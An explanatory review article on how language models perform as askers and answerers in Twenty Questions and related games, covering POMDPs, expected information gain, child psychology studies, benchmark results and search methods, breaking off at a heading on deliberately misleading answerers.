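# Language models as sequential decision-makers: how well they ask questions, explore, adapt and plan

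## The decision loop and the game of Twenty Questions

Sequential decision-making means choosing a series of actions, where each choice changes the situation or what the chooser knows about it. Doctors do it when they order a test before settling on a treatment. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. It makes sequential decisions when people use it as an agent, which means that it acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a conversation, a computer or a game, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next.

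Suppose an agent has to fix a program that crashes. It reads the error message, which is an observation. Several causes could explain the message, some more likely than others. The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it gives these causes, whether it writes them down or only acts as if it had them. It then acts, for example by running the program on a smaller input. The output is a new observation, which should shift the belief. At some point the agent has to stop testing and change the code.

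An exam question, by contrast, gives the model everything it needs at the start. The model answers once, and nothing it writes affects what it sees next. *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023) starts from the observation that models do well on clear questions but can behave unpredictably on ambiguous ones, where it makes sense to ask a clarifying question. In the decision loop, an agent's choices partly determine what evidence it gets, so a poor choice at step two leaves it with less to reason from at step ten, however well it reasons.

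### The loop as a formal model

The usual mathematical description of the decision loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) describes it for language models roughly as follows. At each step the world is in a state *s*, which the agent cannot see, and the agent chooses an action *a*. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The agent then receives an observation *o*, with probability Q(o | s, a), and a reward *r*, a number that measures how good the step was. The task runs for T steps, called its horizon. A discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. At γ = 1 they count equally.

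A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible action, given the agent's observations, actions and rewards so far. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]. If the agent can see the state, the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and the policy needs only the current state. In a POMDP, the agent must use the whole history or a summary that keeps everything needed to choose the best action. The belief *b*, which assigns a probability to every possible state, is such a summary. If two histories lead to the same belief with the same number of steps left, the same action is best after both.

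Bayes' rule tells the agent how to revise *b*. When the hidden state stays put, the rule is short:

b_new(s) = Q(o | s, a) · b(s) ÷ (the sum of that product over all states)

Each state gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted what the agent has just seen.

A language model produces its next action from the transcript, which is the history, and has no separate register for *b*. Experiments are needed to determine whether anything in its behaviour resembles a belief. The formula also assumes that the agent knows P and Q, but in most real jobs it doesn't. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian therefore include a harder variant, the ambiguous POMDP, in which the agent has only a set of plausible models of its environment and must hedge among them.

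### Twenty Questions

Twenty Questions is about the simplest task that combines observation, belief and action. One player, the answerer, thinks of an item, and the other, the asker, tries to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. It was a parlour game by the 1780s, and in a 1786 letter the English writer Hannah More described teaching it at a London dinner party. It became an American radio quiz show in 1946.

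In POMDP terms, the state is the item, which never changes; the actions are questions and guesses; the observations are "yes" and "no"; and T is 20. With truthful answers, Q is always 0 or 1, so Bayes' rule sets the probability of every item that contradicts the answer to zero and scales up the probabilities of the remaining items, the candidate set, to sum to 1. Whoever runs the game chooses the reward. Zhang, Lu and Jaitly give a reward of 1 for a win within five turns, subtract 0.02 for each further turn and give 0 for a loss, so a win on the twentieth turn earns 0.70.

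Twenty yes-or-no answers have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so they can distinguish at most that many items, or half as many (524,288) if the winning guess counts as one of the twenty turns. This is more than enough for a dictionary. In *Twenty Questions*, Denker (2007) points out that an expert who knows the word list never loses and can write down all twenty questions in advance. One way is to number the words and ask for each binary digit of the number. A Polish television version of the game went off the air after two mathematicians began searching the alphabet by repeatedly halving it.

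The trick needs an agreed list. Without one, the asker has to know what sorts of things there are and which properties they share, which is why the game interested psychologists. Mosher and Hornsby introduced it to the study of children in 1966, in work that Bartley (1982) describes in detail in *Experimental Studies of 9-15 Year Old Children's Use of Categorisation*. Ninety boys from a school near Boston, thirty each at about six, eight and eleven years old, looked at 42 coloured drawings of familiar objects and had to find the one the experimenter had in mind. Mosher and Hornsby sorted the questions into two main kinds. A constraint-seeking question covers several pictures at once ("Is it a toy?"), while a hypothesis-scanning question tests a single one ("Is it the hammer?"). They also identified questions that sounded constraint-seeking but tested a single picture, such as "Does it have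 a sail?" when only one picture had a sail. Only five of the thirty six-year-olds asked any constraint-seeking questions, while every eleven-year-old did. The six-year-olds needed 26 questions on average, the eight-year-olds 15 and the eleven-year-olds 11.

Six well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of 42 pictures. Guessing the pictures one at a time in random order, without repeats, takes 21.5 questions on average, and the youngest boys did worse than that.

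Bartley doubts that older children ask better questions because they ask about categories. In later experiments by Denney, with 304 children playing on the same kind of array, the share of category questions rose from about 5% at age six to about 50% at age ten, but the number of questions per game stayed between 12 and 17, with no clear link to age. Children who watched an adult ask good category questions asked more of them but did not finish sooner. Hearing the adult think aloud about which pictures each answer would rule out did help, with six-year-olds going from 34 questions over two games to 22. Constraint-seeking questions differ a great deal in how much they reveal, which is the general reason for caution given in *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* (Ruggeri, Walker and colleagues, 2021).

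Siegler (1977) removed luck from the game. Players aged 13 and 14 searched 24 numbers or 24 letters. Siegler fixed no target in advance and gave whichever answer eliminated fewer items, so every game took at least five questions. For example, he answered no to "Is it between 4 and 14?" because a no removed 11 numbers and a yes would have removed 13. With plain instructions, group averages ranged from 8.4 to 14.0 questions. When Siegler told players that five questions could be enough and gave them three minutes to plan, the averages were still between 7.9 and 9.9. The two puzzles are the same, but halving is an obvious strategy with numbers and not with letters, and the order of play mattered. With plain instructions, players who started with randomly arranged letters took an average of 14.0 questions on them, compared with 10.2 for players who had done the numbers first.

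Twenty Questions is a practical game for language models because it runs entirely in text. The answerer needs only the item and the current question, so a second model can play that part and researchers can repeat the game with hundreds of hidden items. The asker's part is harder. According to Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, the asker must keep track of the conversation, plan questions that divide up the remaining possibilities, and infer a likely item from the answers.

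The result also depends on general knowledge, however. A player who does not know that orchestras rarely include guitars may lose for reasons that have little to do with how well it asks questions. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, limit this problem by hiding one of the world's 40 most populous cities, which even the small model they use as answerer should know about. After every answer, another model, the pruner, deletes the cities that have been ruled out. In one version of the game the asker sees the remaining cities at every turn, and in the other it sees only the conversation. They call these versions "fully observable" and "partially observable", which can confuse a reader who has just read about POMDPs, since the target is hidden in both.

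### Measuring a question in bits

Whether a question was good should not depend on whether the asker got lucky with it. The standard measure comes from information theory. Entropy, written H, expresses uncertainty in bits. For a belief that gives item *i* the probability p(i),

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

When N items are equally likely this is simply log₂ N, the number of perfect halvings that would bring N down to one. Eight animals carry 3 bits and Pedrozo's forty cities carry 5.32. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards, weighted by how likely each answer is:

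EIG = H(now) − [P(yes) · H(after yes) + P(no) · H(after no)]

Suppose the hidden item is one of eight equally likely animals, four of them mammals. "Is it a mammal?" leaves four candidates either way, so the entropy falls from 3 bits to 2, a gain of 1 bit. "Is it the horse?" ends the search one time in eight. Otherwise, seven animals remain, with an entropy of log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. The average entropy after this question is 1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the expected information gain (EIG) is about 0.54 bits.

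| Animals that fit "yes" | Gain after yes (bits) | Gain after no (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 of 8 | 1.42 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 2 of 8 | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 1 of 8 | 3.00 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

Uneven splits reduce the EIG of a yes-or-no question only a little until they become extreme. When answers are free of error, the EIG depends only on *p*, the total probability of the items for which the answer is yes. It equals −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which peaks at 1 bit when p is one half. Unreliable answers carry less information.

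It is easy to forget to average the gain over the possible answers. *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search* (Ruggeri and Lombrozo, 2015) considers ten equally likely explanations for a man's late arrival at work and gives a question about a single one an expected gain of 0.15 bits. That is the gain after a "no", and including the one-in-ten chance of a "yes" raises the expected gain to 0.47 bits. The paper's broader point, that one-item questions are sometimes the better choice, still holds. If a single explanation has a probability of one quarter, testing it gains 0.81 bits on average, more than the 0.72 bits from a question that splits ten equally likely explanations into groups of two and eight.

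EIG also differs from the realised gain that Pedrozo and colleagues score, which is the entropy before a turn minus the entropy after it. An asker who names the right city on the first turn realises all 5.32 bits, even though the question's EIG is 0.17 bits. The realised gains in any game that narrows the set down to one city add up to 5.32 bits, so measuring the average gain per turn is nearly the same as counting turns.

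### What a score can be compared with

A success rate or a count of questions means little without a comparison to random play, which can do surprisingly well. In the city game the limit is 30 turns, so an asker who named cities from the list at random, never repeating one, would win 75% of the time and take 19.1 turns on average, counting a loss as 30. Pedrozo and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, won 77% of its games, only two points more than random play, and averaged 16.0 turns when it could see the list but had its written reasoning switched off. Random guessing also does well in studies of people when there are few candidates. Ruggeri and Lombrozo, in *Learning By Asking*, also ran the ten-explanation task with all explanations equally likely, and players needed between 4.2 and 5.1 questions on average, compared with 5.5 for naming explanations at random.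 The difference is much larger with a thousand candidates, where random naming takes about 500 questions on average and halving takes about ten.

A simple rule would be a more demanding baseline. The city data label each city with its region, country and state, and a few lines of code could pick the label that splits the remaining cities most evenly. Because this rule uses the list of cities, the comparison is fair only if the model sees the list too.

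The highest benchmark is the mathematical optimum. For forty cities, perfect play takes 5.8 turns on average if the asker may ask about any group of cities and the final guess counts as a turn. The optimum is harder to find when only certain questions are available. Meder, Nelson and colleagues stress in *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults* that choosing the question with the highest EIG at every step does not guarantee the shortest game. When researchers can compute the best policy, they often report how far a model falls short of it. In tests with repeated choices among uncertain rewards, this shortfall is called regret.

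Most readers want to see models compared with people, but that comparison is the least controlled. Zhang, Lu and Jaitly recruited 108 unpaid volunteers to guess 30 everyday things and 30 celebrities. The volunteers got 24% of the things and 31% of the celebrities. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, got 49% and 59%. Volunteers could choose to see what an older model would have asked on the previous turn, and the researchers discarded about 7% of the sessions as unusable. It is also unclear how much players cared about using few questions. Denney came to suspect that the number of questions a child asked depended more on how seriously the child took the instruction to ask few than on the child's ability.

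None of these comparisons shows which part of the loop failed. The agent may have asked weak questions, or the answerer may have misled it. It may have received good answers but failed to rule out the possibilities they excluded. Some agents never notice that they lack information, and others keep asking when they already have enough. Outside the game, asking a question usually takes time or other resources, so the agent must weigh asking against acting. Often there is nobody to ask, and the agent can learn only by trying options and observing the results. The rules may be unstated or change partway through. In a long task, an early step may matter only because of what it makes possible much later. Developers can try to train a model in any of these skills, but a gain in one may not carry over to the others.

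## Choosing the next question

When a model asks questions without help, it reads the conversation so far and writes one question. It has to work out which possibilities remain, and no program compares alternative questions for it. Two studies from 2023 tested models under roughly these conditions. Those models are long out of date, but the same errors appear in later work.

### The first tests

Zhang and colleagues built their game from 500 everyday things and 500 celebrities. GPT-3.5 answered the questions. When the item was a thing, it could also reply "maybe", which it did about a fifth of the time. Just before the last turn, the asker was told to guess. It won only if its text contained the item's exact name.

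| Asker | Things won | Celebrities won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% |
| Claude 2 | 21% | 31% |
| Claude 1 | 16% | 29% |
| Vicuna 13B | 18% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 22% |
| Vicuna 7B | 9% | 6% |

GPT-4's rates here are lower than the 49% and 59% it reached on the smaller sets that people also played, so the rates depend a good deal on which items are used.

Vicuna 7B, one of the weak questioners, made three kinds of error in games where the hidden item was a printer. In one game, it established that the item was a tool or device and then asked one at a time whether it was used for communication, transportation, construction, entertainment or cooking. Zhang and colleagues call this early enumeration. In another, it asked whether the item was a thing, then an object, then a material object, then a solid object, which they call redundancy. In a third, it guessed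 a game console after hearing that the device was for work, which they call inconsistency.

GPT-4 made them less often, but it never found "yoga mat". In all five attempts it asked whether the item was made of plastic, was told yes, and from then on considered only typical plastic goods. The question was reasonable, but GPT-4 drew too strong a conclusion from the answer.

To understand how GPT-4 chose its questions, the researchers asked it before each turn for its five best guesses, in a separate prompt that did not affect the game. In a game where the item was a guitar, the first list was a computer, a cellphone, a book, a car and a house. By turn 11 the list was a deck of cards, a book, a paintbrush, a puzzle and dice, yet GPT-4 asked whether the item had to do with music, which none of those five did. After the answer came back yes, its next list consisted of a harmonica, a guitar pick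 and other musical items. So at least in this game, GPT-4 could ask about possibilities outside its top five guesses when those guesses weren't leading to the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate good questions from good guesses by having a different model replay only the last turn of finished games. When the hidden item was a thing, GPT-4's games scored 0.26 when GPT-4 played the last turn and 0.10 when Vicuna 7B did. Vicuna's games scored 0.07 when Vicuna played the last turn and 0.08 when GPT-4 did. A strong guesser barely improved the score after weak questions, and good questions still needed a strong guesser to score well.

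*ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy* (Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2023) used a smaller and stricter test. The researchers gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, lists of 8 or 16 candidates that could always be split evenly. For example, half the items might be weapons and half fruit, with half of the fruit sweet. With 8 items, perfect play takes 3.5 questions on average, including the guess, and naming the items in random order takes 4.5 (the paper gives 4). ChatGPT averaged 7.24, even though the researchers kept only the games it finished successfully. With 16 items it averaged 8.67, compared with 4.5 for perfect play and 8.5 for random naming.

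ChatGPT's first question usually split the candidates almost evenly, but in the 8-item games its second question had an expected information gain (EIG) of zero 39% of the time. Nearly all of these zero-EIG questions failed to distinguish between the remaining candidates, as "Is it a weapon?" would if the answerer had ruled out fruit and only weapons remained. Over whole games on the main 8-item lists, a quarter of the questions were of this kind, and another 13.5% were about candidates that earlier answers had excluded. In about 12% of the games, the answerer accidentally revealed the item and ChatGPT kept asking questions.

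Bertolazzi and colleagues also built lists from properties that ChatGPT itself had attributed to the items, and its play did not improve, so a lack of knowledge about the items does not seem to explain the problem. Telling ChatGPT to write out the remaining candidates before each question helped somewhat. The average number of questions fell to 6.4, and the share of questions about excluded candidates fell to 8.4%. But the share of questions that did not divide the remaining candidates stayed at 27%.

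### Scoring questions with and without a list

If the candidate set is known, scoring a question means labelling each remaining candidate "yes" or "no" for that question. The share of yes labels gives *p*, and the formula from the previous section gives the EIG. A model usually does the labelling. Bertolazzi and colleagues used ChatGPT, which was right 83% of the time on a sample of 180 questions. If that rate holds for each label, a list of eight candidates contains more than one error on average. Scores for single questions are therefore rough, but averages over many games should still be informative.

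A list also makes it easy to get high scores with uninteresting questions. *Game of Thought* (2026) treats the search for information as a game between two players. One of its prompts requires questions that split the items into "yes" and "no" groups of nearly equal size, and another forbids unnatural questions, such as how many words the item's name has. EIG scores these the same as sensible questions that split the list equally well. "Does the name have two words?" and "Is it alive?" are each worth a full bit if they halve the list.

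*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes two substitutes for counting candidates when there is no list of them. In its game, the asker has up to 50 turns to identify one of 858 physical objects. It may ask any question except "What is the object?", so it can ask what the object is made of and get a full sentence back. The main asker was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, which played all 858 objects in each condition.

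The first measure follows a belief about properties instead of objects. After each answer, another model lists the properties that the answer suggests and scores each between −1 and 1. "It's shiny and metallic" might give metal 0.9, steel 0.7 and aluminium 0.6. If a property with score *r* is already in the belief, its weight is multiplied by e^r; if it is new, it enters with weight e^r. The program then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The information gain is the distance between the new belief and the old one, which the paper measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

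gain = Σ b_new(c) · log( b_new(c) ÷ b_old(c) )

Here *c* runs over the properties. For a property that was not there before, the formula uses 10⁻¹² in place of b_old.

The second measure uses ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a knife is used for cutting". A program looks for entries that resemble the answer and keeps the objects linked to at least one of them. The gain is log₂(number of objects before / number after).

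A one-standard-deviation increase in information gain was associated with games 43% shorter on the first measure and 19% shorter on the second.

The 43% needs careful interpretation, because the first measure rises mostly when an answer introduces new properties. If the belief is split evenly between two properties, an answer that supports one of them with a score of 0.9 produces a gain of about 0.09. An answer that instead introduces metal, steel and aluminium, with the scores above, produces a gain of about 22, because each new property starts from 10⁻¹². A long game is more likely to run out of new properties, so its average gain may be low partly because it is long. That would also help explain the measure's strong rank correlations with the length of human games (−0.95 and −0.90).

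Hutson and colleagues have better evidence that the choice of questions matters, because they also changed how the model chose them. Without intervention, Llama asked yes-or-no questions 94% of the time and won 39.4% of its games. It tended to get stuck on one type of question, asking whether the object was made in Ohio, then in New York, then in Germany. The researchers sorted questions into five types (attribute, function, location, category and direct guess) and barred the model from using the same type twice in a row. With this rule, the same model won 80.0% of its games, and its successful games took 12.6 questions instead of 23.3.

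When the researchers required open questions, the success rate reached 97.4%, but this isn't comparable with the standard game because the answer to a question like "What is it used for?" can carry far more than one bit of information. Under the standard rules, GPT-4o won 64.1% of games and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won 74.1%. Two of the researchers won 96% of their games and two volunteers won 89%, but each person played only 40 games.

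### Forty cities

In the game where Pedrozo and colleagues hid one of 40 large cities, they separately varied whether the model wrote out its reasoning before asking and whether it could see the remaining cities. In each condition, each model played every city three times, for 120 games. Qwen3-8B can run with its reasoning on or off. The larger Qwen3-30B comes as two separate models, one for each mode, so the effect of reasoning is harder to isolate. "Llama, game-trained" is Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on language games.

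| Asker | Written reasoning | List shown: won, average turns | List hidden: won, average turns | List hidden: bits gained, of 5.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | yes | 100%, 7.1 | 93%, 14.9 | 5.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | 100%, 8.0 | 10%, 29.1 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 100%, 8.9 | 94%, 15.8 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 77%, 16.0 | 8%, 29.6 | 4.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 100%, 9.3 | 81%, 18.7 | 5.21 |
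| Llama, game-trained | no | 100%, 9.6 | 78%, 17.2 | 5.14 |

Singling out one of 40 cities takes about 5.4 well-chosen questions on average, or 5.8 turns if the game has to end with the city's name. When the models could see the list, the best one needed only 1.3 turns more than that, and most of the others needed two to four more. These small models can mostly choose a decent question when they can see a list of familiar places, with or without written reasoning.

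When the list was hidden, the number of turns roughly doubled for most models. These figures aren't comparable with 5.4, because the asker's instructions, as Pedrozo and colleagues print them, don't mention that there are 40 cities or that they are the world's largest. Given only those instructions, the target could be any city. Singling out one of 10,000 equally likely cities takes more than 13 bits of information, so 14.9 turns is respectable by that standard.

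Qwen3-8B without reasoning produced the strangest result. With the list hidden, it won 8% of its games, although its questions had yielded 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify the city. The missing 0.37 bits correspond to about 1.3 remaining cities. In a typical lost game, then, the pruner (the model that deleted excluded cities) had little more than one city left on its list, but the asker did not name that city in 30 turns.

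This is partly because the bits are calculated from the pruner's list, which the asker never saw. If the answers have placed the city in Pakistan's Punjab province, the pruner probably has only Lahore left. The asker may still have Faisalabad, Rawalpindi and Multan as candidates, and it cannot see that the list is down to one city.

The instructions may have made this worse. One rule reads "Avoid questions that reveal the specific target", and a model that takes this literally will never name a city. A model that reasons first may notice that the game can't end until it does. But neither explanation is complete, since Llama 3.1 8B had the same instructions and the same hidden list, wrote no reasoning, and won 81% of its games. Both Qwen models' win rates collapsed without reasoning, and the larger model also gained less information. Pedrozo and colleagues do not analyse the lost games, so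 it is unclear whether these models refused to guess, guessed wrongly or kept asking questions that got them no further.

Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 8% to 94%, while the information it collected rose only from 4.95 to 5.32 bits. It collected that information in about half as many turns, so its questions were more efficient, but the larger change was that it could now use what it had learned to name the answer. Judged by success rate alone, the model without reasoning would have seemed to ask very poor questions.

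The researchers also had another model extract every question that the asker considered in its written reasoning, and calculated how much information each would have gained. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B considered 9.7 questions per turn and chose the best of them 19% of the time. Qwen3-30B considered 7.6 and chose the best 25% of the time. These low rates are weak evidence of poor judgement, because the calculation uses hindsight. With the list shown, the best question that Qwen3-30B considered gained 1.40 bits on average, although no yes-or-no question can have an expected gain above 1 bit. The "best" question was often a narrow one that would have happened to get a yes. An asker who sensibly chose an even split every time would also score badly on this test.

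### Results for newer models

Newer models still have trouble near the end of a game. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of missing information, tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Early questions removed most candidates, but later ones often failed to separate the similar items remaining. Models whose questions were about equally informative differed substantially in how often they named the right item.

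*AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) tests whether models can reason from objects' physical properties to what the objects can be used for. Among its 15 askers, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 45.9% of games and GPT-5 won 35.5%, both below human players. The setup may understate what reasoning models can do, because it limited each question to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning if the limit includes it. It also counted a game as a loss when a checking model rejected three questions in a row, which happened in 36.4% of GPT-5-mini's games. Without those games, GPT-5-mini's success rate rises from 22.8% to 35.8%.

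In a related puzzle game, *Query Your Way Out* (2026) found lower success rates where models made more wrong guesses. The paper suggests that an early wrong commitment keeps a model searching in the wrong area, much as happened to GPT-4 with the yoga mat. But models that are already struggling will also make more wrong guesses, which could also explain the finding.

*Query Your Way Out*, which appeared in October 2026, discusses models including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Nobody seems to have published Twenty Questions results for models released in the second half of 2026, and those models may do better.

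### Looking several questions ahead

Instead of hoping that a model writes a good question, a program can make it write several and compare them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, do this with a small search tree. Before every real question, the method goes through these steps:

1. The model receives the conversation and the remaining candidates, and proposes several questions.
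2. For each question, the model sorts the candidates into those for which the answer would be yes and those for which it would be no.
3. For each of the two groups, the model proposes follow-up questions and sorts the group again. The tree grows in this way to a fixed depth, at most three questions in the experiments.
4. A formula scores every question in the tree by how evenly it splits its group.
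5. The program adds up the scores along each path and works back to the first question. It weights the yes and no branches by their probabilities and takes a plain average over follow-up questions.
6. The asker puts the question with the highest total to the answerer, deletes the candidates that the answer excludes, and starts again.

The score in step 4 is the EIG with a penalty for lopsided splits:

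score = EIG ÷ (1 + |p_yes − p_no| ÷ λ)

The constant λ controls the strength of the penalty. For example, with λ = 1, a question that splits eight candidates evenly keeps its score of 1, while the score for a two-against-six split drops from 0.81 to 0.54. Hu and colleagues found that plain EIG gave good and mediocre questions scores that were too similar. But in their own comparison with GPT-3.5, the penalty made little difference. The success rate rose from 41.4% to 44.2% on one set of items, stayed the same on another and fell slightly on a troubleshooting task.

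Step 5 averages over the possible follow-up questions, even though a real asker would pick the best one. When Hu and colleagues used the maximum instead, GPT-4's success on common items fell from 71.2% to 63.7%. A likely reason is that the model makes mistakes when it sorts candidates, and taking the maximum favours the question whose score is most inflated by those mistakes.

The tests used two sets of items, Common (111 items) and Things (1,854 items). In the comparison below, every model had the full list of candidates whether or not it used the method.

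| Model | Common: direct | Common: with search | Things: direct | Things: with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.5% | 71.2% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52.3% | 66.7% | 33.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.7% | 60.4% | 28.5% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% | 55.9% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Mistral Large | 26.1% | 31.5% | 13.0% | 18.5% |

Every model improved on both sets. The method also helped when the model had no list and had to write down its own candidates after a few opening questions. GPT-4 went from 48.6% to 55.3% on Common and from 16.5% to 28.0% on Things. Outside the game, in a task with 153 possible technical faults, GPT-4's success rate rose from 43.7% to 67.3%. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 38.1% across all tasks and models, is a relative gain, not percentage points.

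It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from looking ahead. The method already did well with a tree only one question deep, and deeper trees improved the results gradually. This makes sense for Twenty Questions, because if every group of candidates can be split evenly, the question that splits the current group most evenly is also the best in the long run. Looking ahead helps only when a good split now leaves a group that is hard to divide later. Much of the benefit probably comes from making the model propose alternative questions and sort the candidates explicitly, which it did poorly or not at all when it simply wrote the next question.

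Other ways of using more computation did not reliably help. When GPT-4 had to explain each question before asking it, its success rate on Common fell from 50.5% to 20.7%. Written reasoning helped Qwen3 a lot in the city game, but the Qwen models had been trained to reason at length, while GPT-4 had only been told to. Reflexion, a method in which the model criticises its own proposals, reached 67.6% on Common, solving four fewer of the 111 games than the tree search. The gap on Things was wider.

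Two later papers change this method. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) explores the tree selectively. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) trains a model to prefer questions with high expected information gain (EIG), so the model needs no search while playing.

Even with the search, GPT-4 lost 62% of its games on Things, where eleven perfect splits would be enough to identify the item. One weakness is that step 6 deletes candidates outright. If the model sorts the hidden item into the wrong group, or the answerer makes a mistake, the item is deleted and no later question can bring it back. Hu and colleagues suggest lowering a candidate's probability instead of deleting it. BED-LLM, a method by Choudhury and colleagues, chooses questions using Bayesian experimental design.

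## The answerer and its effect on the score

In most recent versions of Twenty Questions, a second language model plays the answerer, so the asker may lose because of poor answers. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), for example, the asker may guess any animal, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answers its questions. An early test, *Chatbots as Problem Solvers* (2023), had ChatGPT play either role or both. It reports correct guesses in 94% of its sixteen games, but this score depends on both the asker and the answerer.

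The permitted answers vary too. The human answerers in *GameArena* (2024) can also reply "Probably Yes", "Probably No" or "Don't Know", and the prompt instructs the asker to tolerate mistakes. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), each answer includes a separate status showing whether the asker has found the exact target. Without this status, an asker that gets a "yes" to "Is it a dog?" could stop too early when the target is a poodle.

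### How one wrong answer loses a game

Suppose the candidates are a whale, a horse, a dog, a cat, an eagle, a canary, a trout and a goldfish, and the hidden item is the whale.

1. "Is it a mammal?" The answerer wrongly says no. The eagle, canary, trout and goldfish remain.
2. "Does it live in water?" Yes. The trout and goldfish remain.
3. "Is it a common pet?" No. Only the trout remains.

Each question split the remaining candidates evenly, but the asker still wrongly names the trout because the first answer ruled out the whale. Small error rates add up. If each answer is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, all the answers in a ten-question game are correct in only 60% of games. At 90%, this falls to 35%.

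An asker can lower a candidate's probability instead of ruling the candidate out, as Hu and colleagues suggested. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) does this with an assumed error rate, ε. After each answer, the asker multiplies the probability of every candidate that fits the answer by 1 − ε and that of every other candidate by ε, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With ε = 0.1, the three answers above leave the trout at 73% and the whale, eagle and goldfish at 8% each. Once the asker learns that the trout is wrong, those three rise to 31% each, so the asker can still win.

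Unreliable answers are also worth less. If *p* is the probability that the true answer is yes, and H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x, the expected information gain (EIG) of a question is

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

If the answerer gives the wrong answer to a yes/no question with probability ε = 0.1, a question that splits the candidates evenly yields 0.53 bits instead of 1, so the asker needs nearly twice as many questions to collect the same information.

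An answerer's mistake does no harm if the program that filters the candidates makes the same mistake. If both classify a whale as a fish, for example, the whale stays on the list. Using one model for both jobs can therefore make a search method look more robust than it would be with a different answerer.

### How often models answer correctly

Grand and colleagues measured answerers' accuracy separately, in a game called Collaborative Battleship. Four ships lie hidden on an 8×8 grid. One player, the Captain, fires at squares and may ask yes-or-no questions, and the other, the Spotter, sees the whole board and answers. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. The researchers then worked out the right answers themselves and kept the 931 questions on which their annotators agreed, a set they call SpotterQA. The human Spotters had answered 92.5% of these correctly and got the rest wrong even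 though they had a bonus at stake.

Fifteen models answered the same questions in four ways: directly, after written reasoning, by writing a short Python program that computes the answer from the board, and with both reasoning and a program. The last two columns split the results for the combined method by question type.

| Answerer | Direct | Reasoning and program | Simple questions | Context questions |
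|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5% | – | 92.8% | 91.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.8% | 94.4% | 97.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 88.2% |
| o3 | 92.8% | 91.4% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2% | 90.9% | 95.9% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 88.8% | 95.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.2% | 78.4% | 86.4% | 66.8% |

Across the fifteen models, programs raised accuracy by 13.2 percentage points over direct answers, and programs with reasoning raised it by 14.7. A small part of these gains comes from formatting errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 23% when it answered directly, mainly because only 31% of its replies followed the required format. Excluding this model shrinks each gain by less than a point. Most of the benefit went to models that don't reason at length by default. GPT-4.1 gained nothing from written reasoning alone and 15 points from programs, while GPT-5 and o3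 already matched people without any help.

About 41% of the questions can't be answered from the board alone, because they refer to earlier remarks or shots, or because their wording is vague or ambiguous. For example, one Captain asked whether any horizontal ships were left and then asked, "is it in either row c or e?" People did almost as well on these questions as on simple ones, while every model in the table did clearly worse. The gap between people and models is widest on questions whose meaning depends on the conversation. People got 96.2% of them right, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4 with programs, got 90.6%. On vague questions, such as whether two ships are close together, people got only 81.6% right, and several models did better.

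Programs don't help if they compute the wrong thing. In one example from Grand and colleagues, the program for a question about row E checks column 5. In another, the program for a question about "row c or e" checks only whether any horizontal ship is left, regardless of row.

A true answer can also mislead. One Captain asked whether there was a ship "on or before c6 or d6", was told yes, and wasted several shots nearby before writing "you lied". The Spotter had meant square A2, which comes before C6. In another game, a Spotter gave a false answer that led the Captain straight to a ship.

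### Answerers that mislead on purpose

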